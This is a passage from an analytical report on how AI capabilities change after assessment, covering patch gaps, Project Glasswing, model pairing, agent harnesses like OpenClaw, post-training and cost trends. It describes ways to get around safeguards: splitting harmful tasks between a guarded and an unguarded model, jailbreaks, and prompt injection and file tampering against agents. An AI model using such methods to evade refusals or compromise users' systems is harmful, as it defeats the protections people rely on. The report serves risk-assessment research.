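| Time until the user has the update | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 0 | 17 days | 18.5 days |
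| 7 days | 0 | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0.5 days |

With an exploit time of two days, the same model gives an attacker 17 days against one user and none against another. The difference comes entirely from the software maker and the user, so no test of the model alone measures it. Anyone assessing GLM-5.3 in August would have had to make assumptions about Mozilla's release calendar and how promptly some 200 million Firefox users restart their browsers.

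Mozilla was already changing that calendar. Until May 2026, it shipped a major version every four weeks with one smaller release scheduled in between, and finished fixes could wait weeks for the next release, according to Meehan (2026) in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*. Mozilla then added weekly release slots, which its managers may skip. From September, it planned to ship major versions every two weeks, according to *Transition in September 2026*. Chrome's patch gap once averaged 35 days. Google has issued weekly Chrome security updates since 2023, according to SecurityWeek, and by July 2026 it was piloting two a week.

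The faster schedule did not stop GLM-5.3. Mozilla released the six versions in Epoch AI's experiment over about 40 days, so each was current for about a week. Ament and colleagues conclude that weekly updates might still be too slow, because their exploits took less than two days and a real attacker could be quicker.

Users also add to the delay. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) puts the time for assessing, fixing, testing and releasing at one to two days, but a Chrome update then has no effect until the user restarts the browser. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself when an update is pending and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to apply most updates without a restart.

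Browsers are among the easier products to update. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI is particularly worried about router firmware and smartphone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. Xiao and colleagues add industrial control systems and medical devices, whose owners may install updates only during fixed maintenance periods. Even the 19-day row of the table is optimistic for such equipment.

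Defenders can also remove a flaw that an attack depends on. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make future patch-gap attacks harder, although it is still unknown whether GLM-5.3 could compromise Firefox 159. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, but the fix made them all less useful against people who updated.

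### Project Glasswing's findings and repairs

Project Glasswing was a much larger attempt to lower the risk in this way. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

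Repairs came more slowly than discoveries, especially in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and found 6,202 serious flaws, by Mythos Preview's estimate. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 of those had been patched. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, as long as Z.ai's whole delay before releasing GLM-5.3. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of the usual 90-day period before public disclosure remained.

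Six months later the public record showed few of them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's ledger of open-source flaws as it stood on 2 November. The ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than on 8 September. VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure". That is too harsh, because the 37,966 findings include a great many that nobody has checked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. The ledger is also probably incomplete, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes listed.

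The quality of the findings is also in doubt. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of 45 reports by early November. He rejected 19 because they were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, but it counts duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix as true positives, according to the glossary published with its figures (Anthropic, 2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company releases too little detail for outsiders to judge its claims.

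The ledger does not cover the partners' own products, where fixes are probably faster. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The figure of 10,000 is therefore good evidence that defenders learned about flaws, but much weaker evidence of how many flaws attackers can no longer exploit. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to them, or the fixes may have come in time.

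### When more fixes mean more exposure

Discovery on this scale has an awkward side effect, since every published fix also points to a flaw in the version people are still using. The number of fixes exposed in this way at any moment is roughly

exposed fixes = (fixes published per week) × (weeks until users have them)

Suppose a developer publishes 10 fixes a week and takes four weeks to deliver them, so about 40 flaws are exposed at any time. If AI tools raise the rate to 100 a week and the developer cuts the delay to one week, about 100 are exposed. Each flaw is open to attack for a quarter as long, but an attacker has two and a half times as many to choose from. Attacks on browsers usually need more than one flaw, and the number of possible pairs grows even faster, from 780 to 4,950.

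Chrome's real figures show a similar rise. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, so the average per version rose more than elevenfold. To keep the number of exposed fixes constant, Google would have had to shorten its patch gap by the same factor. The increase somewhat overstates the danger, because many bugs are of little use to an attacker and Google moves fixes for severe flaws into the current release faster. Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). That total is higher partly because Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds internally, instead of grouping them as it used to.

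Leaving the flaws in place would not be safer, because people with GLM-5.3 can search for unknown flaws too, and a repair permanently removes a flaw for anyone who installs it. Anthropic describes an "interim period" in which people discover vulnerabilities quickly and patch them slowly. How long it lasts depends on how fast updates become and how many flaws remain, and nobody has good figures for the number of remaining flaws.

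Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the main release sooner, and avoid patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private may help less as models get better at reading compiled programs. Mythos Preview could already read compiled Windows code. Google and Anthropic both see rewriting risky components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, as a more lasting remedy.

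Epoch AI makes no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Google, however, writes that its approach keeps the advantage with defenders. Google's evidence is mostly bugs found and fixed, but Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that counts of published vulnerabilities alone are not a reliable measure of security.

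## Other models and agent tools added after the assessment

Mozilla's release calendar changed how much harm GLM-5.3 could do without changing the model's abilities. Other external drivers do increase a model's abilities. After a developer has assessed a model, people can pair it with a second model, connect it to new software or train it further. The original test results remain correct for the model as tested, but its users then have a more capable system.

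### Two models that are safe on their own

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) was the first paper to show systematically that an attacker can accomplish much more by combining a capable closed model with a weaker open-weight one than by using either alone. The closed model normally refuses harmful requests, while the open-weight model may accept them but do the work badly. A developer who tested only one of them could therefore reasonably conclude that it posed little risk.

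They reason that many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weaker one. The capable model's safeguards work as intended, because the attacker never asks it for anything harmful.

A person decided how to divide the work for two of the four kinds of task, writing programs with a deliberate security flaw and making sexually explicit images. The weaker model decided this itself for the other two, writing hacking scripts and writing posts meant to turn particular readers against a politician. It proposed harmless tasks related to the harmful one, then drew on the capable model's solutions. As a control, most of the models also tried the whole task alone, both in one go and in steps, and the table gives the better of the two results.

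| Task | Who divided it | Capable model alone | Weaker model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a deliberate flaw | A person | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | A person | DALL-E 3: 0% | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | The weaker model | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | 21.5% |

The pair's advantage on the political posts was 5% when the posts had to influence one reader and 33% when they had to influence two. This is the weakest of the four results, because GPT-4 simulated the readers. GPT-4 also judged the programs and scripts, and another language model wrote the tasks. Jones and colleagues did not try every way of getting around the capable models' refusals, so a good jailbreak might have worked better than a second model for some tasks. But the increase from 3% to 43% is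 large enough that a fair amount of judging error would not erase it.

On the flawed programs, the gain from adding Claude 3 Opus depended on its partner. Opus raised the success rate by 39 percentage points with Llama 2 70B, by 25 with Mistral 7B and by only 6 with Mixtral 8x7B. It scored 0% alone, so a test of Opus by itself could not have distinguished the pairs. The best partner was also not the model that scored highest alone. Mixtral alone scored slightly higher than Mistral, 25% to 24%, but with Opus it reached 31% and Mistral reached 50%.

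Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, because each new release can be paired with every model already available. This is laborious, since if 100 models are in circulation, the next one creates 100 new pairs. A developer could save effort by testing only with the strongest open-weight model, but the Mistral result suggests that this would sometimes miss the worst case.

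### What later tests of model pairs found

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argued that most safety tests were too easy to measure what a second model adds, since an internet search or an unguarded open-weight model could answer the questions. They selected 50 multiple-choice biology questions, out of 4,800 candidates, that well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1% of them correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 19%, and pairing GPT-5 with a small open-weight model raised it to 45%. The small model alone did about as well as guessing.

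The results also show that pairing models matters less when a model's safeguards block little. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 78% of the questions when asked directly and only 82% with the same kind of pairing, so an attacker has little reason to work around its safeguards. These figures measure access to knowledge. They are weak evidence about the chance of a successful attack, because building a working weapon takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions correctly.

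Brown and colleagues consider judging a user's requests together over time, instead of one by one, a promising defence. Attackers can try to evade it by changing accounts. The provider also sees only the requests sent to its own model, and those are the harmless ones.

Models can also be combined during training. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) that an open-weight model trained on harmless answers from a well-guarded model closed about 40% of its gap with an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry tasks.

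All these experiments used weaker partners than attackers have now. With GLM-5.3 in place of Llama 2, a pair should be able to do more. But the closed model may contribute less, since GLM-5.3 can build exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview without help. For that task, the developer of a closed model has less to fear from pairs than it did in 2024, because attackers need its model less.

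### What an agent harness adds

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent harness is software that turns the text into actions without changing the model's parameters. It sends the model a task and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model replies with an action, the harness carries it out and sends back the result, and the model chooses the next step. More elaborate harnesses also keep notes between sessions, run several copies of the model at once, or have one copy check another's work.

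The first broad attempt to measure what such additions are worth was Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They covered tools, prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on better data. Because benchmarks use different scales, they converted every improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model:

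compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from an addition to a model can be expressed as the compute that would have produced the same score without the addition, divided by the compute used to train the model. Toolformer, a model with a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and learning to use the tools added roughly 0.1% to that. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. By this estimate, the gain on those tests was at least 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²², or about 21. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

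Harnesses could have effects of similar size. One called LATS, which explores several approaches to a problem and learns from failed attempts, let GPT-3.5 outscore a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming test. By common estimates, GPT-4 was trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5. LATS used about 80 times as much computing for each problem.

Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original. These figures are rough because they come from other researchers' papers, which tend to feature the benchmarks where a method does best, and because Toolformer and GPT-3 differed in more than compute. The gain also can't be calculated when an addition makes an entirely new task possible. A bare language model cannot browse the web or operate laboratory equipment no matter how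 long it is trained, so there is no C′ to put in the formula.

Models and harnesses have both changed a lot since 2023. In a 2026 update, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model in more than one harness. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general harness to one built for the task made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They estimate that progress in running models efficiently cuts prices about tenfold a year, so choosing the right harness could save as much as two years of that progress. But some models did worse after a switch, and a few of the specialised harnesses may work well on little beyond their own benchmark.

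The information a harness supplies also affects how well a model performs. Blanco cites results from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known software flaws. With the same harness, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3% of the tasks when it received the least information about the flaw and on 17% when it received the most.

A published score therefore measures a model and a harness together. For example, according to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the company ran its main cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, the programming harness made by its competitor Anthropic.

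### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that runs on the user's own computer and works with many different models. Its developers released it in November 2025, and it became popular in late January 2026 under its original name, Clawdbot. More than 20,000 people marked it as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub within a day, according to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*. After Anthropic objected that the name was too similar to Claude, the project became Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw.

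Existing models could already draft emails and suggest commands, and OpenClaw let them send the emails from the user's account and run the commands on the user's machine. Admin By Request's *OpenClaw Went from Viral AI Agent to Security Crisis* lists messaging apps, files, web browsing and any other service the user links as things OpenClaw can access. Little of this was new in principle, since a harness called AutoGPT had connected GPT-4 to the internet in 2023. But with OpenClaw, more people gave a model this much access, and the access covered more of their digital lives.

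OpenClaw is designed to have broad access to the computer it runs on. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), it typically has the same rights as its user, and its main session runs without a sandbox by default. It can therefore change its own code and settings. In theory, an attacker could use a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a file, a photo or a search result) to switch off OpenClaw's security features.

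Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", small packages that combine a tool with instructions for using it. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that anyone can upload a skill to the project's marketplace, ClawHub. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and install further skills on its own. A model can therefore gain tools after the user has installed OpenClaw, without the user choosing each one.

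Security problems appeared within weeks, and they were of several kinds:

- **Flaws in the software.** Adversa AI describes one, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker take over an agent after a single click by its user. The security company Oasis found that a malicious web page could hijack an agent during ordinary browsing, as *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recounts.
- **Careless installation.** The number of copies that anyone could reach over the internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* later put it at over 135,000, many with safeguards switched off, and judged such mistakes to be at least as serious as flaws in the code.
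- **Unsafe skills.** Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills. Almost 7.1% of the skills on ClawHub exposed passwords, access keys or card details, according to SC Media's *Reports shed light on more OpenClaw vulnerabilities*.
- **Malicious skills.** One that had reached first place in the marketplace's ranking through manipulation secretly sent users' data to an attacker, according to ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*.

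CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) cites a later analysis that found 63,070 live copies, less than half of CertiK's figure, though the two analyses may have counted different things on different dates. The figures are good evidence of how many people were exposed, but not of how many were harmed, because strangers who can reach an agent may not have taken it over.

None of these problems required a better model, and a better-behaved one might not have prevented them. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested OpenClaw with four models by tampering with the files that store its skills, its identity and what it knows about the user. The attacks often succeeded with all four. Under the best of three defences, attacks through the skills still worked 63.8% of the time. Locking the files stopped 97% of the tampering, but it also stopped the legitimate updates an assistant needs in order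 to learn. The researchers conclude that the weaknesses lie in the agent's design, so no choice of model would remove them.

### What earlier assessments had tested

Many of the assessments that developers and governments had published by early 2026 could not have included OpenClaw, because they were done before it existed. They also varied the harness very little. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares the hacking tests in three of them. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each task for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American government institutes allowed ten for o1 and also varied the number of steps, up to 100. None of the testers went on to improve the prompts, reorganise the harness or train the model on its own successes, as a persistent attacker would.

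Wei and colleagues tried this with an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters and a budget of eight hours on a single high-end chip. Without outside help, the model's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. The test used only 36 puzzles, taken from a competition for high-school students, so the figure may not hold for serious attacks. However, a criminal could easily use far more computing time. Some of the improvement also depends on retrying after a failure. Attackers can do that with a program on their own computer, but a login page may lock them out after a few wrong guesses.

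These tests concerned what a model could do for an attacker. With OpenClaw, the people at risk were mostly its own users, and the weak points were in software that the model developers had not written. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested models and agent software together. It ran six agents of this type, with several widely used models, through 205 cases ranging from password theft to business disruption. The purpose was to see how risk spreads once a model can act, which testing only the model's refusals does not reveal.

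### GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model

Further training changes the model, so strictly speaking the result is a new model that needs a new assessment. But once a developer has released the weights, anyone can train the model further, and only the first assessment happens before the release.

GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve through post-training, which is all the training after the first and most expensive stage. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, the product of that first stage, and all of the newer model's improvement came from post-training. The number of working exploits on ExploitGym with a six-hour limit rose from 39 for GLM-5.2 to 130 for GLM-5.3.

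People had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June. An assessment then would have correctly found that it was poor at building exploits, but Z.ai gave it that ability through further training in about two months. Testing the released version of an open-weight model therefore shows only the minimum it could become capable of, which is why the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework also counts what further training could add.

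It is less certain that anyone but Z.ai could have done the same. Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training involved, needs tasks for the model to practise on and a way to reward success. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai's training software is open source, but an outsider would need more than the software. In a passage quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai says its practice tasks resemble "real units of expert work" and cover a broad range of professional workflows. According to SiliconANGLE, the company used specialised AI agents to build practice environments modelled on real software projects, and some exercises took days. A group without these tasks and environments would have to build its own and pay for very long training runs. The old estimate that additions cost less than 1% of the original training may not apply to work on this scale.

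However, cybersecurity is one of the easier fields for building such a collection. Wei and colleagues point out that an attack usually either works or doesn't, so a computer can assign rewards without an expert. If Z.ai could use AI agents to generate the environments, others with access to good models can too. The lack of data probably kept most outsiders from matching GLM-5.3 during the summer, but it is unlikely to stop a well-funded group for long.

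Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it did not intend such a large improvement in exploiting them. The model card also says that cyber capability developed faster than Z.ai expected. Z.ai could not predict what more post-training would do even with its own data and test results, so an outside assessor of GLM-5.2 would have had little chance of predicting it.

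### How much a safety margin can cover

Evaluators can account for much of what changes after an assessment by testing a model in a strong harness, training it further themselves, and adding a margin for whatever they have missed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models for harmful tasks before releasing them, and found that on average they still fell short of its closed model o3.

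There is also evidence that good evaluators don't miss much by using their own harnesses. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared commercial harnesses with the simpler ones it normally uses. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model starts to fail too often. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the simple harness 50.7% of the time, about what chance would produce, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex only 14.5% of the time.

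Gundlach and colleagues found hundredfold differences in the cost of reaching a given accuracy, whereas METR gave the models generous budgets and looked at how far they got, so the two findings are compatible. A good harness may make an ability much cheaper to use without raising its limit by much. Both the cost and the limit matter for a risk assessment, because attackers have limited budgets too.

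The size of the margin is harder to settle. METR (2024) tried to estimate it with GPT-4 on 195 tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, and METR's work on prompts, tools and the choice of actions added another 8, which was not statistically significant. If a developer treats 50% on such a test as dangerous and its model scores 30%, the model would count as safe to release with a margin of 8 points but not with one of 26. The right figure depends on whether outsiders can only change the harness or can also repeat the developer's kind of training, which depends on whether the weights are public.

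Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin and cite Anthropic's from 2023 as an early example. The company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated its threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. This builds in caution, but someone still has to choose the numbers. Eli and Joel tried to predict future improvements for use in risk assessments in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

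GLM-5.2 would have been a hard case for any of these methods. Doubling its ExploitGym result as a precaution would have given 78 exploits, far below GLM-5.3's 130. GLM-5.2 never succeeded on Anthropic's test of taking control of a program, so multiplying that score would still have given zero. Adding a fixed number of points would have avoided that problem, but nothing in GLM-5.2's score indicated how many to add.

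A margin on a test score also covers only improvements in the ability that the test measures. It can allow for a model that solves 40% of hacking puzzles instead of 30%, but not for one that reads its owner's email, holds the owner's passwords and installs tools written by strangers, because those are new routes to harm. Compute-equivalent gain fails for the same reason when a tool makes a new task possible. Assessors can list the tools and permissions they assumed and ask what would happen if users granted more. This exercise might have worked for OpenClaw, since AutoGPT had already shown the general idea, but it cannot cover a tool that nobody has thought of.

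How long a margin has to last depends on how the model is released. The developer of a closed model can watch for new uses, restrict a risky tool and reassess the model a few months later, so the margin only has to last until the next assessment. Davidson and colleagues accept that such monitoring could justify a smaller margin. The margin for an open-weight model has to last as long as people keep copies of it, and they soon use those copies with new tools. For example, the page for Unsloth's *GLM 5.3 GGUF*, a shared version of GLM-5.3, already includes the command for running it in OpenClaw.

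## Falling prices for computing and for running models

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, one of the first models to write convincing paragraphs of English, because it worried about misuse. By March 2026 anyone could train an equally good model for about $40 in rented computing. No assessment of GPT-2 itself could have measured this thousandfold fall in cost, because it came from outside the model.

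### The cost of reproducing GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this left time between releases to study the risks and benefits. In one study, which OpenAI described in August, 72% of a group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Another study found that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda.

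OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model could help only while others were unable to build the same model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that this strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate and requiring specialised knowledge. They showed that two master's students with no experience in language modelling could reproduce many of the model's results. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated it. An undergraduate in Munich also used free computing from Google for a similar project, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*.

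By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the largest version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without a release. The assumption that GPT-2 was hard to copy therefore proved wrong within months, before prices had fallen much. Since then, the cost of replicating it has fallen enough for hobbyists to afford.

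| Date | Model | Training time and machine | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 168 hours on 32 Google TPU v3 chips | $43,000 |
| 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | Not given | $50,000 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips | $300 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours on the same machine type | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 2.02 hours on the same machine type | $48 |
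| 9 March 2026 | nanochat | 1.80 hours on the same machine type | $43 |

nanochat is free training software by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The last cost in the table applies the $24 an hour that nanochat gives as the price of renting the machine. Apidog, a software company, lists a still faster run of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same price.

These costs cover one successful training run but not the experiments that led to it. Matching GPT-2 means reaching its average score on 22 benchmarks, and the result varies from run to run. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times. Their average score was just above GPT-2's, but three runs fell short.

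### Cheaper chips and better methods

Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* credits the savings to better hardware, software, algorithms and training data. Published trends give a rough idea of the hardware's share. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the increase since 2023 at 49% a year. If the older rate held until 2023, a dollar bought about 13 times as much computing in early 2026 as in 2019:

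2² × 1.49³ ≈ 13

The total cost fell by a factor of about 1,000, which leaves a factor of about 75 for software, methods and data. This split is approximate because some methods need new chips. One nanochat record, for example, uses a fast 8-bit number format that older chips do not support.

Training times on a fixed type of machine show the effect of better methods directly. Between October 2025 and 9 March 2026, nanochat's training time fell from 12 hours to 1.8 hours on the same kind of hardware. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that training the smallest version of GPT-2 took 45 minutes in early 2024 and 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025, a reduction by a factor of 19. Hobbyists compete for these records, so progress on GPT-2 may be faster than on models that attract less attention.

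Some of the improvements came from outside the project. The largest improvement among nanochat's 2026 records cut training time by about a quarter and came mainly from switching to a dataset that Nvidia had published. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. He credits the next record entirely to an automated research program that searched for improvements using a smaller model.

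Karpathy, quoted by Willison, estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years. Costs for newer models may be falling faster. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Together with a 49% annual improvement in chips, that would cut the cost about ninefold a year.

These rates soon lead to very different costs. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, the upper figure Pilz and colleagues cite for GPT-4. Three years later, an equally capable model would cost about $6.4 million at GPT-2's rate and about $140,000 at the faster rate. Neither figure includes staff or specialised training data. But even at the slower rate, many more companies could afford the computing.

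### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect means that reaching a given level of performance requires less money over time, so more people can afford it. The performance effect means that a given amount of money buys a better model. Both follow from one formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute. The function f_h, which depends on chip prices, converts i into a number of operations. The function f_a, which depends on training methods, converts those operations into performance p. As chips and methods improve, both functions rise, so a given p requires less spending and a given i produces a higher p.

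If a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual each have a constant budget, then as efficiency improves, the large company can train a model with some dangerous capability first, followed by the medium-sized firm and eventually the individual. By then, the large company has an even better model, which it can use to find and repair flaws before people with weaker models exploit them.

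This supports the idea behind Project Glasswing, but only where defenders can turn a better model into protection. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so much that a better model does not help defenders enough. The leader's advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. For example, computers could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so more computing could add little. Similarly, an attacker gains little from a stronger model once a cheap one can reliably exploit the same flaw.

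The example leaves out some advantages of large companies. They keep many of their best methods secret, and their budgets grow much faster than other people's. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than chips have become cheaper.

The example also assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. If a developer releases a model's weights, nobody else has to pay for its training. People who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August 2026 needed only enough money to run it. The price of running an open-weight model therefore matters more than the price of training an equivalent.

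### What the same cyber test costs with different models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists the prices of its hacking tests alongside the scores. It compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models from Anthropic. One test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

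A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also made a fairer comparison by using only shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these tasks, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12.

These figures use the prices developers advertised for their own services. AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. Prices also depend on discounts and profit margins. A low price could rise if a company stopped subsidising its service, although other hosts can compete with the developer by offering the same open-weight model.

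The price affects risk because an attacker can use the savings to try again. If each run has an independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows what $1,000 buys. The 2% success rate is invented, and the last column gives the success rate each model would need to have a 20% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Model | Price per run | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success at 2% per run | Rate per run needed for a 20% chance |
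|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | 11 | 20% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 | 35% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 | Nearly 100% | 0.027% |

V4-Pro could therefore match Opus 4.5 for the same money even if it succeeded in only one of about 3,800 runs. Halving its price would halve the success rate it needs, with no improvement in the model.

### Why the success rates differ

Success rates differ between models. In AISI's network test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. If a model cannot perform a necessary step at all, it will fail whether it gets 11 runs or 840. AISI could not determine whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a step or because they could not sustain a long plan.

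Repeated runs are not fully independent either. Suppose a model always succeeds against 2% of networks and never against the others. Its average success rate is 2%, but repeating the attack on the same network does not raise the chance of success. The formula fits better when small random choices decide whether a run succeeds. Failed attempts against a live target can also alert the defenders, making the next attempt less likely to succeed.

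Standard tests use too few runs to reliably detect the low success rates that matter for a cheap model. AISI gave each model ten runs on the network. A model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all ten about 82% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.027% would almost always fail all ten. Finding such a rare success would take thousands of runs. At V4-Pro's price, 3,800 runs would cost about $4,500, which an institute could afford for a few important tests but perhaps not for every task and model. Evaluators could also report how success changes with spending, as AISI does in its chart of completed steps against tokens, so that readers can see how much a lower price would increase success.

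### How fast prices for running models fall

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Using data from April 2023 to March 2025, Epoch AI found a much wider range, from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. It found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The steepest falls came in the final year of the data, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will last.

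The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark, but by a factor of only 3.2 on another. No single rate applies to every kind of work, and these benchmarks do not measure attacks.

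Prices were still falling in autumn 2026. In September OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026). Epoch AI cites the general trend against the claim that reasoning will remain an expensive burden. A developer pays once to train a model and again each time it is used, but the cost of a given capability can still fall quickly.

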